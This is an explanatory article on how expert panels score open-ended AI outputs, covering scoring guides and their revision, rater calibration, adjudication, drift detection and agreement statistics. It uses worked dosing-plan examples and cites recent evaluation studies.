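# Expert panel scoring of AI outputs: shared guidelines, borderline cases, linked errors and rater agreement

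## What an expert panel does when it scores AI outputs

Expert panel scoring is a way to grade an AI system's work when no program can check it against an answer key. Several experts in the field score the same output separately under one set of written rules, and a procedure agreed beforehand combines their scores into a single result. Examiners have long used this method for essays, musical performances and practical tests. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, published the first edition of its guidelines in 1987 (Baldwin, Fowles and Livingston, 2005, *Guidelines for Constructed-Response and Other Performance Assessments*). People who evaluate AI have borrowed most of the method's steps and much of its vocabulary.

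### Outputs without an answer key

Expert panels are useful when a task has many good answers; multiple-choice and single-number answers don't need one. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, calls an answer open-text when the candidate writes free prose and no key can list every acceptable version. *MedRealMM* (2026), a medical test built from Chinese online consultations, assumes that several replies may suit the same patient at the same moment, so matching an AI's reply to the physician's actual reply would mark down sound advice.

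Long work products are harder still to score because someone has to open and inspect the files. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which gave AI agents real freelance projects, evaluators compared each result with a human professional's version and judged whether a client would accept it, which was not feasible to automate at the time. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), AI agents wrote papers on open scientific problems. Scoring against criteria written in advance matched all 41 expert verdicts on whether a paper had followed its assigned direction, but agreement fell as the questions moved towards scientific merit.

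A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof written in a formal language, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. A proof in ordinary prose needs a reader who can follow each step.

Some panels read the records of what AI agents did, which list every command and reply. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) had five people read such records for signs that a test was faulty, for example that the answer sat in a file the agent could open. Reading them takes background knowledge. The designers of CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, left out software on purpose. Its absence looks like a broken test environment, and AI tools that scanned the same records sometimes reported it as a fault.

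AI judges still do a lot of scoring, since experts are slow and expensive. The panel therefore has a second job, which is to provide the scores that the judges are checked against. McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021), in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, a later ETS document, warn that the case for automated scores can often be no stronger than the case for the human ratings behind them.

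### From draft guide to reported score

A *rater* is a person who scores outputs, here usually an expert in the subject. The *scoring guide*, or rubric, is the set of written rules that all raters apply. Each requirement that is scored separately is a *criterion*, such as "The plan states the correct dose."

Experts begin with the scoring guide, deciding which features of an output count and how many points each carries. A feature's importance can matter more than the effort it takes. Baldwin and colleagues give the example of a health-care examination in which asking the patient's name takes seconds but could carry a heavy weight because it prevents treating the wrong person. They also advise testing the criteria on real responses, revising them and testing them again before any score counts.

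Next the raters practise, a step called *calibration*. The audit in *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of 240 office tasks for AI agents, is a useful example because it includes nearly every step of panel scoring. All its raters first scored the same eight outputs and discussed the wording of the guide. The organisers then discarded the practice scores.

Panel members do the real scoring independently. In the same audit, two raters judged each of 240 outputs, marking every requirement as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. They submitted their ratings before seeing each other's and did not know which AI system had produced the work. Hiding the ratings matters because, as Nagl reports, graders drift towards a grade they have already seen. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, instead had one surgeon grade all 224 AI answers to real patient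 cases, and nineteen physicians then reviewed the grades. Such a review can catch mistakes, but a reviewer's agreement with an existing grade is weaker evidence for it than the same grade given independently.

*Adjudication* is any procedure for settling conflicting ratings. Liu and colleagues sent each disputed requirement to a third rater, whose decision was final. Sharma and colleagues used discussion and majority view, while the reviewers in Mohl and colleagues' study examined ambiguous cases together until they reached consensus.

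The panel then combines the settled ratings into one score, often using weights. Sharma and colleagues rated free-response answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy (weight 0.40), clinical reasoning (0.30), thoroughness (0.15) and clinical relevance (0.15). An answer that earns 2 for accuracy and 4 for everything else has a plain average of 3.5 but a weighted score of 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.2. The weights reflect a judgment about what matters, and a different panel could defensibly choose others.

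The last step is to report *agreement*, which means how far independent raters gave the same scores to the same outputs. The calculation has to use the ratings from before adjudication, because adjudication removes the conflicts. Liu and colleagues did this and found Krippendorff's alpha values between 0.969 and 0.994, where 1 means perfect agreement. The automatic judges under audit did less well, with scores that differed from the panel's by an average of 3.8 points on a 100-point scale for spreadsheets and 9.6 for presentations.

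High agreement between raters does not guarantee *validity*, which is whether scores measure what they are meant to measure. McCaffrey and colleagues point out that an error every rater makes will not show up as a difference between their scores. Three pharmacists using a guide that lists a wrong dose could agree on every output and be wrong each time.

### Four forms of score

Panels do not all produce the same kind of number.

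- An *absolute score* places one output on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for accuracy.
- A *pass-or-fail criterion* poses one question about the output that a rater answers with yes or no.
- An *error count* subtracts points for faults, as in *NPCBench* (2026), a test on the care of a throat cancer, where a major error costs two points and a minor one costs one.
- A *pairwise comparison* sets two outputs side by side, and the rater picks the better.

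A quality score and a pass-or-fail verdict can rank the same systems differently. Sharma and colleagues gave each free-response answer both a quality score and a verdict on whether acting on it would be acceptable care. Claude Fable 5 passed 5 of the 21 free-response cases and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed 3, but ChatGPT had a slightly higher average quality score, 2.37 against 2.33. The gaps are small and there are few cases, so the results are weak evidence about which system is better.

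How much an error lowers the score depends heavily on how the guide grades severity. *DiscoX* (2025), a test of expert translation, deducts 2 points for a minor error and 50 for an extremely critical one, so a single decision about severity can outweigh two dozen minor errors.

In pairwise comparison, raters don't have to decide what a score of 3 means, but the work can still be slow and raters can still disagree. For *GDPval* (2025), experts compared unlabelled work products from their own occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Winning a comparison also doesn't show that an output is good, since both of the treatment plans being compared could be dangerous.

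### A worked example: one mistake or two

The following case is fictional, and the drug has no real counterpart. An AI system must write an infusion plan for a patient who weighs 176 lb. The instructions call for 5 mg of the drug per kilogram of body weight, in a solution of 4 mg per mL, over 2 hours. The plan has five parts, each worth one point:

1. weight in kilograms: 176 ÷ 2.2 = 80 kg
2. dose: 80 × 5 = 400 mg
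3. volume: 400 ÷ 4 = 100 mL
4. rate: 100 ÷ 2 = 50 mL/h
5. advice on monitoring the patient, which uses none of these numbers

A program could check the first four parts. The fifth needs a clinician.

Output A gives the weight as 88 kg because it divides the pounds by 2 instead of 2.2. Its later steps are correct except that they use the wrong weight. Output B makes the same mistake and also divides the volume by 4 hours instead of 2. Both outputs give sound monitoring advice.

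| Part | Answer key | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg | 88 kg | 88 kg |
| Dose | 400 mg | 440 mg | 440 mg |
| Volume | 100 mL | 110 mL | 110 mL |
| Rate | 50 mL/h | 55 mL/h | 27.5 mL/h |
| Monitoring | sound advice | sound advice | sound advice |
| **Points** | **5** | **1** | **1** |

The wrong weight is an *upstream error*, a mistake in an early part that later parts depend on. Unlike monitoring, dose, volume and rate are *dependent outputs*, because each takes its value from the part before it.

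Scored against the key, A and B both get 1 out of 5, although A contains one mistake and B contains two. The second mistake doesn't lower B's score, because its rate would have differed from 50 mL/h anyway and 55 and 27.5 count as equally wrong. If the developers of system B fixed only the second mistake, its score would not change.

How a panel should score the two plans depends on what the score is for. Anyone who followed either plan would give the patient 10% too much of the drug, so 1 out of 5 for both may be enough for a hospital that wants to know whether a plan is safe to use as it stands. A developer who wants to know which steps the system can carry out learns almost nothing from that score. The panel could instead use a carry-forward rule, which judges each later part as if the earlier wrong result were right.

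### What makes the scoring difficult

Raters interpret the same guide differently. Suppose a third plan gives the weight as 79.8 kg, a more exact conversion, and the dose as 399 mg. One rater takes "80 kg" in the guide literally and gives no point, while another takes it to mean the nearest kilogram and gives full credit. Nagl describes a German mock law examination in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average. Those graders had a model solution but no point scheme. A shared guide narrows the spread but does not eliminate it. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a co-author who had not worked with the community participants applied the finished criteria and compared judgments with the person who wrote them. Their agreement varied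 widely between objects and was particularly low for the guide cane, partly because the co-author lacked context that the writer had taken for granted.

Some cases stay unclear even when everybody reads the guide the same way. A plan might name the right signs to monitor but leave out how often to check them, and two competent clinicians could defend different scores. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of AI agents on microscope image analysis, a cell biologist skipped 188 of 1,273 yes-or-no items (about 15%) because the answer was not clear from the files. Mohl and colleagues describe an agent in a hacking test that broke into a program with a secret key it had apparently memorised from public sources. The human grader was unsure whether this was a flaw in the test or a fair use of public knowledge, and recorded a 1 on a scale from 0 to 3.

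Parts of an output can depend on one another, as they do to a mild degree in the dosing plan. According to Nagl, German examination law forbids penalising a candidate again for reasoning that is wrong only because of an earlier mistake, though examiners keep some freedom over how much weight to give the later fault. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has assessors record each underlying error once and link its effects to it. The problem is greater in office work, where the 60 tasks by Liu and colleagues that span several file types require 343 outputs in total. A wrong total in a workbook can reappear in the report and the slides, so raters need to know beforehand whether to penalise it once or three times.

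## How experts write and revise a shared scoring guide

Experts rarely get a scoring guide right on the first attempt. They write a draft, use it to score a small set of outputs, identify where and why they disagree, and revise the draft. They repeat this until a new round of scoring produces few disagreements that better wording could prevent. Then they freeze the guide so that they score every output by the same rules.

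### Writing the first draft

The experts begin by listing what a good output needs and which mistakes would do harm. They turn each item into a criterion that tests one thing. "The plan gives the correct dose and explains it clearly" tests two things, and a rater who finds a correct dose with a muddled explanation can't answer yes or no. Criteria should not overlap, or an output may lose credit twice for the same fault.

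Experts writing a scoring guide can choose how finely to split the criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels in their survey of rubrics for language models, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. With a holistic rubric, the rater gives one overall judgment. With an analytic rubric, the rater scores several dimensions separately, and with an atomic one, the rater answers yes or no to each of the smallest checkable statements. Smaller statements make it easier to see where two raters disagree, but require more judgments for every output.

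For *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate scoring guide for each of 450 questions about online privacy, safety and security. One specialist drafted the factual criteria and a second checked them, often doing further research and making extensive changes. The team also compared the guides for similar questions, so that answers to two victims of the same scam would earn credit for the same advice. An answer earns 1, 2, 3 or 5 points for each criterion it meets, by including something useful or leaving out something false.

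One of the questions is about Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. The user asks why a "bridge", an unlisted way into the network, conceals the use of Tor if governments can look up bridges too. The factual criteria add up to 21 points:

- 5 for saying that a full list of bridges is hard to obtain
- 5 for saying that some tools disguise the traffic
- 3 for confirming that governments can find and block bridges
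- 3 for not claiming that governments can easily block them all
- 5 for not claiming that bridges fail to conceal the use of Tor

An answer that never mentioned Tor would still earn the last 8 points, or 38%, so a low score on this scale is worse than it looks. Meiklejohn and colleagues chose this method over deductions so that every score would fall between 0 and 1.

If a criterion has more than two score levels, the guide has to define each one. A specific definition such as "names the signs to watch but not how often to check them" is easier to apply than "partly adequate". The experts then add *anchor examples*, real or constructed outputs with an agreed score. These help most near the boundary between two levels, where raters hesitate.

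Some teams screen the draft guide for faults before any rater uses it. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a language model flagged criteria that were ambiguous or tested several things at once, so that experts could look at those first. An expert, not the model, then kept, rewrote, split, merged or deleted each one. An independent reviewer repeated the check on the revised version. Most guides needed two or three passes before they stabilized.

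People revising a guide also have to look for missing criteria, which have no wording to flag. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a test built on business-school cases, annotators first judged whether the question and the instructor's solution were usable. For *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the people who would write the criteria attended question-and-answer sessions, and their questions led to further clarifications of the instructions.

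### Testing the draft on a pilot set

The experts next score a pilot set, ideally with good and bad outputs from several systems. They work alone, as they will in the real scoring. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of AI advice, raters may not discuss scores until independent scoring is over, and they write a sentence or two to justify every score of 0 or 3. These notes help the panel work out why two scores differ.

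How experts fix a disagreement depends on its cause. In *APTER* (2026), a method for training models with expert-grounded rubrics, experts who review an AI judge's scores first decide whether the fault lies in the response, the judge or the standard. If the standard is at fault, they record a correction to it rather than only changing the score, because a new score would fix one output while the faulty standard would still affect later ones.

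For example, suppose the drug in the fictional dosing plan can lower blood pressure. The first draft of the guide has only one line on monitoring, "Monitoring advice is adequate." Three clinicians score ten pilot plans and agree on only five. They go through the other five and find four causes of disagreement.

| Cause | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | Two plans named the right signs but not how often to check them. One clinician called this adequate. | State what the advice must contain. |
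| Missing rule | One plan said only "follow hospital protocol". | Add a rule for this answer. |
| Missing information | One plan relied on alarms, but the task did not say whether the patient was on a monitor. | Add the fact to the task and have every system write a new plan. |
| Real difference of view | One clinician wanted readings every 15 minutes and another accepted every 30. | Choose a limit and record the dissent. |

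The panel adds to the task that nurses on this ward take readings by hand. It also rewrites the criterion:

> *Version 2.* The plan specifies (a) blood pressure and heart rate as signs to check, (b) how often to check them and (c) when to stop the infusion. "Follow hospital protocol" alone specifies none of these.

On ten new plans the clinicians agree on eight. The two remaining conflicts concern a plan that says to check "regularly" and another that says to stop "if the patient deteriorates". The panel has also not yet written down the limit it chose for the interval. It revises the text again:

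> *Version 3.* The plan (a) names blood pressure and heart rate as signs to check, (b) gives an interval of 30 minutes or less and (c) gives a measurable reason to stop the infusion. Meeting all three criteria earns 1 point, meeting two earns half a point, and meeting one or none earns 0.

The anchors use wording from the pilot plans. "Check blood pressure and heart rate every 15 minutes and stop if systolic pressure falls below 90" scores 1 point. The same advice ending in "stop if the patient deteriorates" scores half a point, and "monitor vital signs regularly" scores 0.

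Revision can also shorten a guide. On 5,000 mathematics questions, the refinement step in *APTER* changed 93% of the sets of criteria, and the average set shrank from 4.82 criteria to 4.09.

### Criteria drift

The pilot would still be necessary even with better drafting. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a circular problem called *criteria drift*, in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria.

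They observed it in nine practitioners who had built software on language models. Each tried EvalGen, a tool that helps users write automatic checks for AI outputs. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had identified up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. The participants chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and saw which automatic checks matched their marks best. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud. Seven started with the criteria, and two graded some outputs first.

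Participants drifted in two ways. They wanted to add criteria when they met a kind of fault they had not foreseen, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Five of the nine did both. Two of them required the extracted names to be proper nouns and at first rejected any output with an exception, but after seeing more outputs they wanted only most of the names to be proper nouns. Trying to avoid drift also caused trouble, as when one participant twice gave a bad mark to stay consistent with earlier marks, not because the output seemed bad.

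Both participants who graded first found it useful, and one of the others said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. But grading first did not end the drift. Participants kept refining their criteria and sometimes went back to change earlier grades.

This was a small study of developers who worked alone for less than an hour, so it doesn't show how much an expert panel's criteria would change after several pilot rounds. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because they were adapting to the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to the way courts never finish interpreting the law. If they are right, a panel has to choose when to stop revising its criteria, and it may have to start again when a new AI system produces new kinds of faults.

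### Learning from outputs or fitting the guide to them

Experts who change a guide after reading outputs may have learned something about the task, but they may also have fitted the guide too closely to the few outputs they read. Similarly, a statistical model can *overfit* its training data and do badly on new cases.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, had five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users write criteria before and after seeing AI outputs. For each of three tasks, these participants spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the instructions alone, then about 15 minutes reading three AI answers and adding or revising criteria. Five language models did the same tasks.

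The experts drew on their professional knowledge in the first round. Dietitians, for instance, set limits for added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre. They wrote no criteria at that stage about whether an answer was easy to understand, but wrote an average of 4.2 after reading the answers.

Some of the later changes look like learning, as when one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling, which she considered potentially harmful, after an answer had recommended them. Other changes look more like fitting the criteria to the particular answers the experts had read. After one answer opened with a verdict on a breakfast cereal, a dietitian required answers to say right away whether a product was an ideal choice, though a good answer could just as well give the reasons first. The criteria from experts, lay users and language models also became more alike in the second round, because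 all three groups wrote about features of the same three answers.

Szymanski and colleagues do not establish how much of the change came from learning, and they did not test whether the later criteria produced more reliable scores. A panel can get some evidence of learning by trying the revised guide on new outputs from other systems. The experts have probably learned something if a new criterion helps them find real faults in those outputs, but if it mostly lowers the scores of sound answers that are organised differently, they have probably just copied a feature of the first batch.

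The order of work can limit the problem. Szymanski and colleagues advise experts to write their criteria before they see any output and to check them later for errors and omissions. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, annotators had to write at least three criteria of their own before the AI's answer appeared, and they saw the automated rubric only after they had graded that answer. By contrast, each *HelpBench* specialist could consult a machine-written draft and had two sample answers while drafting. This shows the drafter what AI systems actually get wrong, but makes it easier to overlook whatever the draft and both answers leave out.

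### A list of errors built in two phases

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, listed the errors that AI systems make when they answer questions about scientific papers, then tried the list with new experts and new outputs. Their system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model.

In the first phase, two scientists asked 68 questions about papers they had written and commented on the answers. The scientists and a model developer then attached short labels to the comments. Of the 49 distinct labels, 20 were used by both the scientists and the developer, 15 only by the scientists and 14 only by the developer. Over three two-hour meetings, the whole team sorted the labels into seven categories, such as incorrect answers, incomplete answers and failures to combine several papers. They removed the labels about misleading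 content because many different errors can mislead a reader. "Misleading" describes an error's effect, so a developer would learn little from it about what to fix.

For the second phase, ten more scientists each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them. They first commented freely on the answers, then used a checklist based on the first phase. All seven categories came up again in the free comments. The scientists also added three types of invented content to the list: false mathematics, false technical details, and false claims about general science or related research. For example, one answer explained diffractive optics through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction, the principle they work on. The finished list has 20 error patterns.

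The checklist seems to have changed what the experts noticed. Without it, all ten spotted misinterpretations of a paper, but only one noticed invented citation details. With it, eight found them according to the paper's table, although the text names only five. Everyone used the checklist second, so part of the gain may come from looking twice. The three new types of error were not on the checklist, and nobody searched for them systematically. A written guide helps raters find the errors its writers thought of, so a panel that wants to hear about other errors should leave room for free comments.

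### Freezing the guide and changing it later

Once a pilot on fresh outputs turns up little new, the panel stops editing the guide and gives it a version number. The raters then train on that version.

Even a frozen rule may need explaining. *Beyond Omission* (2026), which tests whether AI answers in Bengali and English contain critical information, had already frozen its rules when an AI judge got only 25 of 30 safety checks right in a trial. The researchers then wrote down how the rules applied to the unclear cases, without changing any anchor, scale or pass mark. They fixed this clarification before building the final test items, so they could not tailor it to those items. In the final test, the judge got 95 of 99 safety checks right, which was still below their threshold.

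The researchers then rechecked eight disputed reference scores and changed six, each time towards the judge's score. Rechecking only disputed items can raise agreement but is very unlikely to lower it, so the agreement figure from before the recheck is safer to rely on.

An AI system's answer sometimes differs from the reference solution because the question is faulty. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tested AI systems on 106 theoretical physics problems with 504 parts, and marked each part right or wrong. When an answer differed from the reference solution, they checked both against the question as the AI had received it, looking for mistakes in the question and the reference before they blamed the system.

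One problem asked for "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N". This can mean derivatives with respect to N or with respect to log N, and the results differ by a factor of N. For N³, the first reading gives 3N² and the second gives 3N³. Zhang and colleagues accepted either reading from every system, as long as the answer stated which one it used and applied it throughout. This was fair because the question didn't specify which reading was intended.

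They could have rewritten the question, but then every system would have had to answer it again. They did follow such a rule for changes made while building the test. A reworded question went to a new solver who saw only the question, and a revised solution or criterion led to another review of the existing attempt. They also stored a *hash* of each version, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file, to check that the final files were the ones they had reviewed.

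Panels need the same discipline when a rule changes after scoring has begun. Suppose the clinicians have already scored many dosing plans when one plan says to attach a continuous monitor. It gives no interval, so under version 3 it fails (b), although continuous readings are better than one every 30 minutes. The panel decides that continuous monitoring meets (b), and it records the decision in a log:

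- the date and the version of the guide
- the plan that raised the question
- the old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change
- which earlier scores the change could affect

The panel has to apply the new rule to every system, including those it has already scored. Suppose systems A and B each wrote 100 plans, and 20 of each system's plans include a continuous monitor and meet (a) and (c). Each of these plans gets half a point under the old rule and a full point under the new one. If the panel scored A before the change and B after it, B would get 20 × 0.5 = 10 more points than A for identical advice. That is 2% of the 500 points available, enough to reverse a close ranking.

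The raters therefore rescore the affected plans, preferably without knowing which system wrote them. If the log and the raters' notes don't show which plans were affected, the raters have to recheck that criterion in every plan. The old scores are also worth keeping so that readers can see how much the decision changed the results.

### What more detail cannot do

Adding more rules to the guide won't settle every case, because an answer can use the words a detailed rule requires and still be wrong. A dosing plan that says to stop the infusion "if systolic pressure falls below 40" meets (c) because it gives a measurable reason, although the patient would be in grave danger long before that. If the panel instead required a figure between 80 and 100, it would reject a sound plan that uses mean arterial pressure, which has a different safe range.

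In the study by Shankar and colleagues, for example, participants wanted no hashtags in the output, and EvalGen turned this into a search for the "#" character. One participant was happy with "Nike" as long as the symbol was gone. Another did not want the name at all if it had appeared only as a hashtag, so the check, though exact, did not test what that participant wanted.

Experts write such rules too. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, one dietitian required answers to say "high" rather than "likely high" when a food contained more than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. She may have had a good reason, since a patient could take "likely" as a sign of doubt. But two answers with the same advice would get different scores because of one word.

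Panels can reduce the problem by specifying what the reader must learn and leaving the wording open. Several criteria in *HelpBench* give credit if an answer "states or implies" a fact, and Zhang and colleagues accepted other notations and any valid derivation. This leaves some of the judgment to raters, who may disagree about what an answer implies. Some participants in the study by Szymanski and colleagues deliberately left criteria broad to mark where people would need to talk. This is reasonable if the panel has also agreed on how to settle any resulting disagreements.

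## How raters are trained and kept consistent

After the experts freeze the scoring guide, the raters still have to learn to apply it the same way. Version 3 of the dosing-plan guide requires "a measurable reason to stop the infusion", and two clinicians could disagree about whether "stop if the patient faints" is measurable. Panels train their raters on practice outputs before the real scoring and check them as they score.

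### Practice scoring

In calibration, each rater first scores the same practice outputs alone. The raters then compare scores and reasons, agree on how the guide applies wherever they differed, and score another set. They repeat this until they reach a level of agreement the organisers set in advance. Each round should use new outputs if possible, since raters may remember the agreed scores for old ones.

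Ofqual, England's exams regulator, describes how seven exam boards train and test examiners in its *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014). Senior examiners first agree on marks for a selection of real scripts. At a training meeting, examiners typically mark and discuss practice scripts one at a time, while a team leader records whether their marks are converging. Boards that train examiners online then test them on at least five to ten further scripts. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend that such a test cover the whole score scale, which would show whether raters can recognise bad answers as well as good ones.

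Recent AI evaluations have used shorter rater training. Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, asked four laboratory physicians to judge how three AI models interpreted 100 blood counts. The physicians first practised on 20 reports, repeating the exercise until they reached consensus and a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of at least 0.7. Their agreement in the real scoring was uneven. The intraclass correlation, an agreement measure with a maximum of 1, was at least 0.75 in 9 of 12 results for DeepSeek R1, but only 0.602 when the two junior physicians rated the clarity of GPT-5's answers. That figure is for the average of the two physicians' scores, so one physician's scores alone would be less reliable.

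In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked with six senior counsellors, each with over 20 years of experience with thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. After one day of training, the counsellors scored ten pilot cases with an intraclass correlation of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 0.95). They then scored 150 real cases independently. The pilot figure may overstate their usual agreement, because they had just discussed the rules.

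In the office-task audit by Liu and colleagues, raters scored eight practice outputs, two for each of the four kinds of task. Liu and colleagues discarded these practice ratings and report no pass mark for the round, so the evidence of consistency comes from the paired ratings in the real scoring.

Passing a small practice test is weak evidence that a rater agrees with the experts. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), raters had to reach at least 80% agreement with expert ratings in a session with five practice questions. If a test had five ratings and required four matches, someone who matches the experts only 60% of the time would pass about one time in three. With 20 ratings and 16 required matches, the same person would pass about one time in 20.

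Raters also need to write down what they agree on in discussion. The three raters in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) scored five practice sessions alone and then met with a moderator to settle unclear points. They left the anchors unchanged and took only informal notes, so a rater who joined later would have struggled to learn how the others interpreted the guide.

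### Safeguards during scoring

A rater who knows which system wrote an output may be influenced by the system's reputation, and deleting the name does not always hide the source. DeepSeek R1 was the only model in the blood-count study that displayed its reasoning, so Ye and colleagues removed those passages and showed the physicians plain text in random order. Liu and colleagues hid the automatic scores and file names that could reveal the source.

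Zhong and colleagues decided that they couldn't hide the models' identities, because they kept the answers as original PDF files or screenshots to preserve tables and layout, which left each platform recognisable. They shuffled the cases instead. Shuffling spreads out the effects of tiredness but doesn't stop a rater from favouring a model she recognises. ChatGPT came first on seven of the eight scores, and some of its lead could reflect such a preference. Converting the answers to plain text would help hide the models' identities, but raters couldn't then give credit for a table that makes a dosing plan easier to follow on a busy ward.

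The order in which raters see outputs affects their scores because raters get tired and compare each output with the one before. *Response drift across frontier large language models* used a Latin square, in which every model appears equally often in each position. Its raters were told to do no more than 60 evaluations per session.

The organisers also have to decide which rater scores which responses. If one harsh clinician scored every plan from system A, the system would look worse than it is. McCaffrey and colleagues recommend assigning responses at random and limiting how many responses from the same test taker one rater scores, partly to prevent a *halo effect*, in which a rater's impression of one answer affects the score for the next.

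Random assignment works best when different raters score some of the same outputs. Liu and colleagues had three raters for each kind of task and rotated which two scored each output. With 60 outputs, each pair shares 20 and each person rates 40, so the organisers can compare every rater with the other two. This works only if the raters score independently.

### Catching drift

Raters who pass every test at the start can still change how they score later. After reading 50 weak plans, a rater may begin to think a mediocre one is good. McCaffrey and colleagues call this *rater drift*, a change over time in the unspoken standards that raters use.

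Exam boards look for such changes with *seeds*, answers that senior examiners have already marked. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), most boards that mark on screen mix seeds at random into live marking, without telling examiners which answers are seeds. If an examiner's mark is very different from the senior examiners' mark, the board may stop her from marking until she has retrained, and it may check and correct her earlier marks. In 2014, about one script in 20 was a seed, or one in ten at the International Baccalaureate. Two boards also required examiners to pass seeds each day before they could mark, and three automatically locked out anyone who failed too many.

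If 5% of dosing plans are seeds, with scores already agreed by experts, a clinician who scores 40 plans a day would see about two. Two seeds are enough to show that she is using an old version of the guide, but detecting a drift of half a point would take many more. On small panels, the experts who agreed on the seed scores often do the scoring as well and may recognise the seeds. Some exam boards solve this by testing senior examiners on scripts they haven't seen before.

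Detecting slower changes requires comparing new scores with old ones. McCaffrey and colleagues describe a testing programme that took 2,000 responses from the previous three years, mixed them with current ones and had raters score them again. The programme flagged a task for investigation if the new average at any score level differed from the old one by more than 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

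AI judges need the same check, since a provider can replace the model behind them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models that graded the same essays. Severity changed in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the changes, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays.

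### Three kinds of inconsistency

Seeds and overlapping assignments can show that a rater's scores are inaccurate. The panel's next step should depend on the pattern of her errors, which agreement statistics alone do not reveal, as the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* points out.

Suppose three raters score four dosing plans on a 10-point scale, and each plan already has a score agreed through careful discussion. Ana is 2 points too harsh on everything. Ben is accurate on plans for adults and 4 points too harsh on plans for children. Cleo is accurate on Monday and 4 points too harsh on Tuesday. All three are 2 points too harsh on average, so the organisers add 2 to every score. Each cell shows the score before and after this correction.

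| Plan | Agreed score | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, scored on Monday | 8 | 6 → 8 | 8 → 10 | 8 → 10 |
| Adult, scored on Tuesday | 6 | 4 → 6 | 6 → 8 | 2 → 4 |
| Child, scored on Monday | 7 | 5 → 7 | 3 → 5 | 7 → 9 |
| Child, scored on Tuesday | 5 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 |

The correction fixes all of Ana's scores but leaves all of Ben's and Cleo's wrong by 2 points. Ben needs a separate correction for children's plans, or a conversation about why he marks them down, since he may have noticed a danger the others missed. Cleo's Tuesday plans need rescoring. If her severity changed from one plan to the next, no correction could recover her scores, and the panel would have to replace them or average them with other raters' scores.

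Exam boards also distinguish consistent errors from erratic ones. Ofqual reports that if an examiner is consistently two marks too lenient but still within tolerance, the board can deduct two marks from all her scripts. If her marking is erratic, someone else re-marks them all. Examiners who mark on paper usually get no feedback on their first sample, because feedback would change their severity halfway through and a single correction would no longer fit. A panel scoring AI outputs must also choose between helping a rater improve and keeping her errors constant enough to correct.

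A consistently harsh rater does not bias a comparison if every rater scores everything. The four raters in *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative work by teams with and without AI, gave average scores from 3.05 to 5.36. All four scored every team, so their differences in overall severity cancelled out in comparisons between teams. The raters still disagreed in other ways, and the correlations between their team scores were only 0.35 to 0.55.

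Subtracting averages is misleading when raters score different outputs. Suppose Dev scores three plans for straightforward patients and gives 9, 8 and 7, while Eva scores three plans for patients with kidney failure and gives 6, 5 and 4. Both are right, because the AI systems did worse on the harder patients. Their averages are 8 and 5, and the overall average is 6.5. An organiser who attributed the gap to rater severity would subtract 1.5 from each of Dev's scores and add 1.5 to each of Eva's, making both sets 7.5, 6.5 and 5.5. If Dev's plans had all come from one system and Eva's from another, this would erase a real difference of three points. Both raters need to score some of the same plans before the organiser can attribute any of the gap to them.

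### The many-facet Rasch model

Statisticians can estimate the quality of the outputs and the severity of the raters together. The usual tool is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which Linacre introduced in 1989. A facet is anything that systematically affects scores, such as the output, the criterion or the rater. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the basic equation, here without the labels for individual outputs, criteria and raters:

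> log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower score. The other symbols are:

- θ, the quality of the output
- δ, the difficulty of the criterion
- λ, the severity of the rater
- τₖ, the extra difficulty of moving from score k − 1 to score k

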